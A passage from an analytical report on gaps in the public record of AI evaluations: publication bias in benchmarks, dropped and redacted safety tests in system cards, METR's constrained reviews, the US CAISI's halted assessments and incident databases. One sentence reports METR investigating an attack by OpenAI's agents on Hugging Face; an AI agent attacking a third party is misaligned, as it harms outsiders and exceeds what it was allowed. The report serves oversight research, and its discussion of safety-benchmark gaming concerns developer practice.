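The test would also miss some kinds of selection entirely. A benchmark counts as reported if even one developer has published a score on it, so if Google publishes its score and Meta withholds a worse one, the benchmark is still in the reported group. Many scores also came from Epoch or other outside evaluators, who may have filled in results that a developer left out. These outside scores make the capability estimates more reliable, but they make it harder for the test to detect withheld results.

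### Tests for unpublished results in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals. When no registry lists the trials in advance, statisticians look for signs of missing trials in the published results. Most of their methods need a standard error for every result, but developers often publish benchmark scores without one.

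If a benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, an analyst can estimate the standard error from the score p and the number of questions n:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. This calculation doesn't work if the developer averaged an unknown number of runs, picked the best of several answers or used a weighted score.

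A funnel plot shows each trial's estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise trials at the top. Small trials scatter widely around the true effect and large ones lie close to it, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If researchers leave small trials with poor results unpublished, one of the lower corners is empty. Egger's test, often used with the plot, measures this asymmetry by checking whether the estimated effects change systematically with their standard errors. Asymmetry can also have other causes. For example, small trials may include sicker patients, who benefit more from the treatment.

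Funnel plots do not work for a single benchmark, even when the standard errors are known. Each model has its own true score, so the points have no common centre. All models also answer the same questions, so their standard errors are similar and the points do not form a funnel. An analyst could instead use many benchmarks of different sizes and plot how far each published score lies above the linking model's prediction. Chance affects scores more on small benchmarks, so if a developer published mainly lucky results, its scores should exceed the predictions most on the small benchmarks.

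A p-curve shows the distribution of statistically significant p-values, those below 0.05. If there is no real effect, the values spread evenly, and 20% are below 0.01. If the effect is real, small values are more common. For example, if trials have a 50% chance of reaching significance, about 54% of the significant results have p-values below 0.01. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses until one was significant.

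Benchmark scores don't come with p-values, because a score of 85% doesn't test a hypothesis. The claim that one model beats another can be tested, but calculating the p-value requires the standard error of the difference. This depends on how often the two models fail the same questions, so the analyst needs each model's individual answers. Yang and Chen had these answers for the Open LLM Leaderboard, but a p-curve would have discarded 391 of their 394 comparisons as not significant. Developers also have little reason to care about the 0.05 threshold. They are more likely to want a score just above a rival's, so an unusual number of narrow wins in launch posts would be a more relevant warning sign.

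Selection models try to correct the bias as well as detect it. In the version that the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy published in 2019, z is a result divided by its standard error and p(z) is the relative chance that such a result gets published. The published results then follow this rule:

density of published z ∝ p(z) × density of all z

Without selection, the density of z-statistics should change smoothly around 1.96. If there are five times as many published results just above 1.96 as just below it, significant results are about five times as likely to be published as other results. Suppose the record contains 30 significant results and 10 others. If researchers published every significant result, the 10 others represent 50, and the true share of significant results is 30 of 80, or 37.5%, instead of the 75% in the record. The published data determine the ratio of five,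 but not how many results are missing. If researchers published only half of their significant results, and therefore a tenth of the others, there were 160 results in all.

Andrews and Kasy estimate p(z), the probability of publication given the result, either from repeated studies or by comparing studies with different standard errors. Both methods fail when an analyst can't reconstruct a score's standard error. Epoch's reruns resemble the repeated studies, but they cover eight AI models, which is too few to estimate p(z). The statistical model also has to include the right selection rule, such as whether a score beats the previous AI model's.

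For benchmarks, measuring the missing scores is more direct. An outsider could randomly choose model-benchmark pairs for which the developer has published no score, run them, and compare the results with the linking model's predictions. If the developer tended to withhold bad results, the new scores would fall below the predictions on average. The predictions in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are typically off by about 10 percentage points. With independent errors of that size, an analyst would need about 85 runs for an 80% chance of detecting an average shortfall of 3 points.

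## Safety evaluations in system cards: dropped, late and redacted results

Developers have less reason to publish safety tests than capability benchmarks, because a bad result can delay a release or worry customers. Most published safety results appear in system cards. An analyst can find missing results by putting a developer's successive cards in a table, with a row for each AI model and a column for each test, and looking for tests that have a result for one model but not for the next.

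An empty cell in a table of system card results can mean that the developer didn't run the test, ran it and kept the result private, or switched to a different test. If a model has no card, its whole row is empty. When developers withhold bad results, the table makes models look safer than they are. On tests of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, a high score is the bad result, so selective publication would make models look less capable in system cards, although it makes them look more capable in launch posts.

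### How much developers report

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the 2025 edition changed its indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The index also covers training data, computing power and other subjects, so it doesn't measure how many safety tests disappeared. More direct evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time.

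Outsiders can rarely fill the gaps from other published results. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models on all kinds of benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

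*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The checklist covers, for example, how many questions a test contains, which safeguards were active and how well human experts did. It assesses only the reporting, so a bad test with a full description can score well.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. No report stated concretely what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion about the model's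 abilities. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and the study excluded companies that had published too little to compare, so typical reporting was probably worse. All three reports predate STREAM, so the study can't show whether reporting improved afterward.

Missing details can change how a result looks. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is inexact because the experts took a harder version of the test.

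The same virology test also shows how a column can keep its name while what it measures changes. OpenAI asked o3 to pick one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid a real gain in a dangerous ability. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

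### Removed categories, late cards and saturated tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to rate models on persuasion, their ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. In February 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "medium", one level below the rating that would have blocked its release. In April it removed persuasion from the framework, which ended the series of ratings. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. These measures may reduce harm, but they don't produce a comparable rating for each new model. OpenAI had already rated o1 "medium" in 2024, so the GPT-4.5 rating gives little sign that the company was avoiding a sudden bad result, though nobody outside it knows how it would have rated the next model.

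Developers release some models before their system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later. The version of the card that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June. A late card eventually fills the gap, but until then the record lacks the newest model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card because it did not consider the model a frontier model. If developers skip only weaker models, the trend at the frontier stays intact, but each developer decides which of its models count as frontier models.

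A developer can also fill in part of a row by inference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. This can be a sensible way to save effort, but an analyst should mark the value as inferred in a table, because copying an old result forward can hide a small change. Medical researchers face the same problem when they replace a missing measurement with the patient's last one.

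Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research became uninformative as models improved. Anthropic listed the tests individually in its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, when scores were already close to the maximum. In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, so they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic still published the scores but expected to discontinue the tests. It based its conclusion about the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

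A score at the ceiling still gives a lower limit on ability, but the survey depends on employees' judgement, which proved unreliable in METR's first developer trial. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on the staff survey and on non-public tests, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

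### Developers' control over outside evaluations

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing results, but they often need access that only the developer can give, and the developer sets conditions on it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

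METR had worked under similar conditions before, on its 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR said the report left out details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected the conclusions.

Anthropic had more direct influence on the text about Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks during 10 business days of access and drafted a summary of its evaluation. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final version for the system card. Readers can't tell from the final text what Anthropic changed, although METR could have refused to sign it.

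Several of METR's other reports suggest that developers do not simply suppress criticism. For example, METR published its negative review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

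These statements cover only the evaluations that METR published. If a developer blocked an entire evaluation, readers might never learn that it had taken place, so the gap would be truncation. Evaluators also depend on developers for future access. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

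### METR's redacted study of Anthropic

In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study drew on 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It said its extensive redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table roughly what is missing, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

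According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the missing parts include most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Without that analysis, readers can't judge how much confidence to place in METR's published conclusion that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

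The redacted evidence matters because METR's estimate is close to one of Anthropic's limits. 80,000 Hours describes this limit as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to monitor its internal development more closely and to have made its AI harder to steal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI in September.

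If progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8, just under the limit. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6, so the published figures can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

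The study also showed the effect of leaving out unreleased models. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR used the same index of benchmarks but included newer models that Anthropic had not released, and got 1.9 times. Without those models, thezvi argues, the public record could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. The difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its figure. But outsiders could not have calculated METR's figure, because unreleased models have no public cards.

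Publishing everything might still not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### The case for withholding results

Some omissions probably make the world safer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's study harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He also acknowledged that the information is commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell which reason carried more weight.

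The security argument for withholding details is stronger for biological tests. A detailed description of a test could show a malicious reader which steps towards a weapon are hard and how a model helps with them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent party and print a statement by that party in the report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for withheld details if the report included such a statement. METR played a similar role for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR describes the redactions and judges that the evidence is generally clearly represented.

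Developers also have good reason to stop running saturated tests, which take up staff time during a tight release schedule. Publishing the questions of a test that still works can contaminate it. A series of results can also become misleading before scores reach a ceiling. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a developer has made a model safer or merely trained it to do well on safety benchmarks. In the second case, continuing the series would show an improvement in safety that isn't real.

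Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes there in her own name, wants developers and evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. Other companies need the details to copy a safety measure, and outside scientists need them to judge whether an evaluator did good work. She accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time rule out full openness. For instance, when METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

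These reasons more often justify withholding a test's contents than hiding the fact that a developer ran it. A developer can usually disclose that it ran a biological test, that it withheld the result for security and that a named outsider saw the result, without helping anyone build a weapon. Sometimes the score is also sensitive, as with an unreleased model, but the card can still include the reason for omitting it. For a saturated test, the card needs only a final score, or a limit such as "at least 95%", and a note that the developer has stopped using the test.

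### Following a test from card to card

To find dropped tests, an analyst has to define each column of the results table narrowly. The two versions of the virology test need separate columns, or a switch between them will look like a change in ability. Each cell gets a result or a code for the gap, such as "withheld for security", "at ceiling", "inferred from another model" or "not mentioned". When a test stops appearing, the analyst records its last published result and any reason the developer gave.

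The analyst can then compare how often tests vanish after good and after bad results. Here is an invented example with 40 cases in which a test appeared in one card and could have appeared in the next:

| Last published result | Cases | Test vanished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the previous model's | 24 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Worse than the previous model's | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |

Tests disappear three times as often after bad results. But if the results made no difference, at least six of the nine disappearances would still follow bad results about 7% of the time. This probability comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. An analyst would need about 46 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

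The comparison also understates selection. A developer decides what to publish after seeing the new result, while readers know only the previous one. Suppose a developer withholds 40% of bad results and 10% of good ones, and that 70% of results are of the same kind as the one before. The shares of tests that vanish are then:

after a bad result: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

after a good result: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

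The developer withholds bad results four times as often as good ones, but the table shows a ratio of only 1.6. Detecting the difference between the two groups' shares would take about 200 cases in each group. If the previous result didn't predict the new one, both shares would be 25% and the method would detect no difference.

A developer may also drop tests after bad results without wanting to hide them, because models already score near the maximum and the tests can no longer measure improvement. On tests of dangerous capabilities, high scores are the alarming ones, so a developer that drops only saturated tests will drop these after bad results. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests can help separate this explanation from concealment, because a score near 100% on them is good news. A developer concerned only with saturation should drop both kinds of test when scores approach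 the maximum.

The count must also include bad results that developers keep publishing. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that the model, when tested as an agent with its extra safeguards off, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also reported that it handled conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 did. An analyst who counted only the results that disappeared would miss this evidence against selective publication.

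The public record is still too small for the comparison to work well. A single card may contain dozens of tests, but they often disappear together. OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its framework, for example, left several columns empty. The changes documented here come from a handful of decisions by three companies, each with a different stated reason. Outside reruns also help less here than with capability benchmarks, because a public model's safeguards may block its answers on dangerous subjects. A low score would then not show what the model could do without those safeguards.

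Page counts don't show which test results are missing from a system card, though they are much easier to collect than a record of each test. As the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's card for that model ran to 150 pages, while Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies mentioned tests without giving the results. A long card can disclose more omissions because it mentions more tests, and a card can grow by twenty pages on other subjects while dropping a biological test. A page count also couldn't show that, within the o3 report, the documentation was noticeably better for one test than for another.

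## The US government's public model assessments, halted in June 2026

The US government can see more of a model's dangerous abilities than most outside testers can, because AI companies often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests these versions. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration gave it the name CAISI and, by November 2026, had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

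CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to stop. Two more came out in July, but by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Five assessments of Chinese models

| Published | Models | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark, and much easier to misuse |
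| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, with heavy censorship in Chinese |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, tested jointly with the UK | Far below the best US models at cyberattacks, but willing to attempt them |

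All five assessments were of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tests American models, but these appeared in the reports only for comparison. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit models for testing. It also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some of them on unreleased models.

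Coverage was therefore selective before the halt. It depended on the developer's country, which is recorded, but weighting can't correct for this because CAISI had published no reports on American models to weight more heavily. The American scores in the comparison tables are a poor substitute because CAISI chose those models to match the Chinese model being assessed. For example, it included GPT-5.4 mini in a cost comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro because no other US model was close enough in price and performance.

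CAISI's reports stopped including censorship results before June. Its first report, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In December, CAISI (2025) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions to the test, so these figures aren't comparable with the September ones, though it retested two DeepSeek models on the new version. The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two July reports contained no censorship results. The May report came out before the reported June instruction, so the instruction can't explain why that report lacked them.

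### The halt and the confidential framework

The 5 May announcement disappeared from the government's website within a week, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. In June, a Wall Street Journal story, republished as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, quoted unnamed people who said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while the White House completed an executive order on AI.

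In the order, which he signed on 2 June, Trump asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and told security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Journal's sources said officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. In her quoted reply, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied this, but said the entire administration was working closely together.

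Members of Congress from both parties objected. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and another White House official to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". On 13 August, Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the block on publication. He also objected to the missing results on censorship and propaganda.

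CAISI released its last two assessments between these letters. CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results nine days later. Either the instruction was narrower than the Journal's sources suggested, or officials later relaxed it or allowed exceptions, but the public statements don't show which.

CAISI's leadership was also changing. The White House had removed one director in April after four days in the job, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director took over as acting head and still held the post in November.

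By early August, the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but it kept the text confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing. If a company doesn't disclose a test, the missing result is truncated.

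Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit to enforce the request. A White House spokesperson responded that the government would not "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

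According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government refused in a letter of 30 October to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

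In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

### National security, rivalry and muted findings

The official reason for secrecy is national security, and the White House says some tests may contain classified information. Attackers could use detailed results to choose a model and learn what it can do. But defenders can also use them as a warning, and CAISI could publish an overall score without the details. Budd supported giving the National Security Agency a role in testing but still wanted CAISI to publish results.

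The Journal's sources described a contest between agencies. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If this account is right, the halt may have had little to do with the test results.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that White House control could lead officials to change or mute findings in deference to the AI industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring more prominence and money to CAISSI, whose regular budget is only $10 million a year.

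No public evidence so far ties the halt to a particular result. The last assessment before June put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier, a result the administration had little reason to hide. Lutnick had praised the first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". In July, CAISI still published a less flattering comparison, which put GLM-5.2 only six months behind. This is evidence against a simple effort to hide Chinese progress, but it has little bearing on the unpublished tests of American models, where a bad result would embarrass companies that the administration supports.

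If officials classify results because a model is very good at cyberattacks, the data are missing not at random, and the public record makes AI look less dangerous than it is. The July reports fit this pattern only partly. Both were about models well below the US frontier in cyber capability, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also included scores for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Six days later, the written findings on Kimi K3 gave only averages for the best US models.

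### Comparisons that outsiders have lost

CAISI kept testing models after the instruction to stop publishing, according to the Journal's sources in June and two people who spoke to Transformer in July for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The results therefore exist, but outsiders can't use them or tell how many are missing. NIST's deleted May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gave a figure of more than 40 evaluations, which survives because the announcement also went out as an email bulletin.

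The main loss is an independent estimate of the capability gap between Chinese and American models. CAISI calculated it with a simpler version of the linking model used for benchmarks, in which tasks differ in difficulty but share the same slope. It scaled capability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success on a task by ten. In May, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high.

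The estimated lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. In cyber capability, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. However, part of the fall in the overall lag may come from a change in the tests. The May assessment included a test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI left this test out in July. Another full assessment using the July tests would have helped show whether the gap was closing, but the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber capability.

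Without new assessments, readers have to rely more on what developers report. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with models that were eight months old. If an analyst continued CAISI's series with developers' figures, China would suddenly appear to catch up by about six months, even if only the source had changed.

CAISI's figures were more reliable for this purpose because it had chosen its tests before seeing the results. Some were also private, so developers could not have trained on them. On the public SWE-bench Verified, CAISI (2026) measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 60%. Contamination could explain the wider gap on the private test, but the two tests also require different skills.

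Press reports are much stronger evidence of the halt than the publication dates, which would not have revealed it on their own. The five assessments came out 74 days apart on average, but the longest gap, from December to May, was 140 days. By 8 November, 108 days had passed since the Kimi K3 report. If CAISI published at random times at its earlier average rate, about 23% of gaps would be at least that long. Without a new report, that probability would not fall below 5% until March 2027.

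### How far British tests fill the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times the funding of CAISI, its US counterpart, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. It also contributes more to the public record on American models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. These findings are useful, but they do not measure how far one country's models are behind another's. They also reach the public through the developers, who publish the system cards.

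*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how such tests can help analysts extend a trend in cyber capability. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models in earlier tests did so in six or seven.

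The report can't extend CAISI's overall series because it includes no tests of mathematics, science or general software engineering. Even its estimate of cyber capability has a wide confidence interval. That estimate is based on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks in which models try to exploit flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. CAISI combined several benchmarks for the other models.

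Scores on the same benchmark can also differ between reports. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment, but the joint report lists it at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32%. If ExploitBench were a single task on CAISI's scale, Kimi K3 would lead GLM-5.2 by about 69 points using the joint report's GLM-5.2 score and 95 points using the earlier one. Analysts should therefore compare the two models within the joint report.

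Analysts could link other British results to CAISI's scale only if both institutes had tested several of the same models, as with the two versions of SWE-bench. This could work for cyber capability, but not for the abilities that only CAISI's private tests measured. Other evaluators can write similar tests, but they can't run new models on PortBench or on CAISI's private test of resistance to hijacking unless CAISI shares the tasks.

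## Public incident databases: counts that follow the news

Nobody has a complete list of the harms that AI systems cause once people use them, whereas a government that tests AI models knows how many tests it has run, even if it publishes none of them. Three public databases try to build such a list, mostly from news articles, so their counts depend on what journalists cover as well as on how many harms occur.

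### Three ways of collecting incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit an article, court filing or social media post. Editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group all reports of one event into one incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the database in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), when it held 962 incidents, each with 1 to 58 reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the latest yearly count as 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

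The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Its scope is wider. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing among the repository's subjects. Published figures for AIAAIC are mostly running totals. *AI for All* (2024) counted 575 incidents in March 2023, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives 905 for May 2024. By September 2024, the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues". It grew by about 11% in those four months if the 905 excludes issues, or by 57% if it includes them.

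The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that it says scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million stories a day. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method in use since November 2024. A news platform called Event Registry groups articles into events and tags those related to AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. In September 2025, the OECD was still reprocessing its older entries with this method. Until it finishes, any graph that crosses November 2024 has a series break.

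Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300 a month. At that rate, it would record more than 3,600 a year, about ten times the AIID's count for 2025.

Part of the difference comes from double counting. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article about a lawsuit, published months after the event, as a new incident. It also includes general stories about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

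AIID entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The database had 12 matches for the same question in 2025. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests of chatbots and three were general accounts, including one of OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 people or conversations, and two entries accounted for nearly all of them.

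Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three databases, removed the monitor's reports of events without harm, and grouped records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the monitor. A count for the most recent year is provisional. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, a median of 117 days separated the start of the harm from the date on the record. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the AIID's figures for past years also keep changing. To compare 2024 with 2025 fairly, an analyst needs counts taken equally long after each year ended, such as six months.

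### Six places to lose an event

The table gives an invented example of an event lost at each of the six stages, or filters, that Mengesha and colleagues list.

| Filter | What has to happen | Event lost at this filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A hospital's scan-reading program misses slightly more tumours than its doctors did, and nobody compares the two |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI caused it | A woman refused a loan blames the bank clerk, who had only passed on a model's decision |
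| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | An app wrongly suspends a delivery driver and deletes its messages to him after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company compensates a customer for bad chatbot advice, on condition that she keeps it secret |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper in Indonesia covers a wrong dose recommended by an AI system, but no contributor reads it |
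| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | A recommendation system gradually makes its users lonelier, without any single event that an editor could enter |

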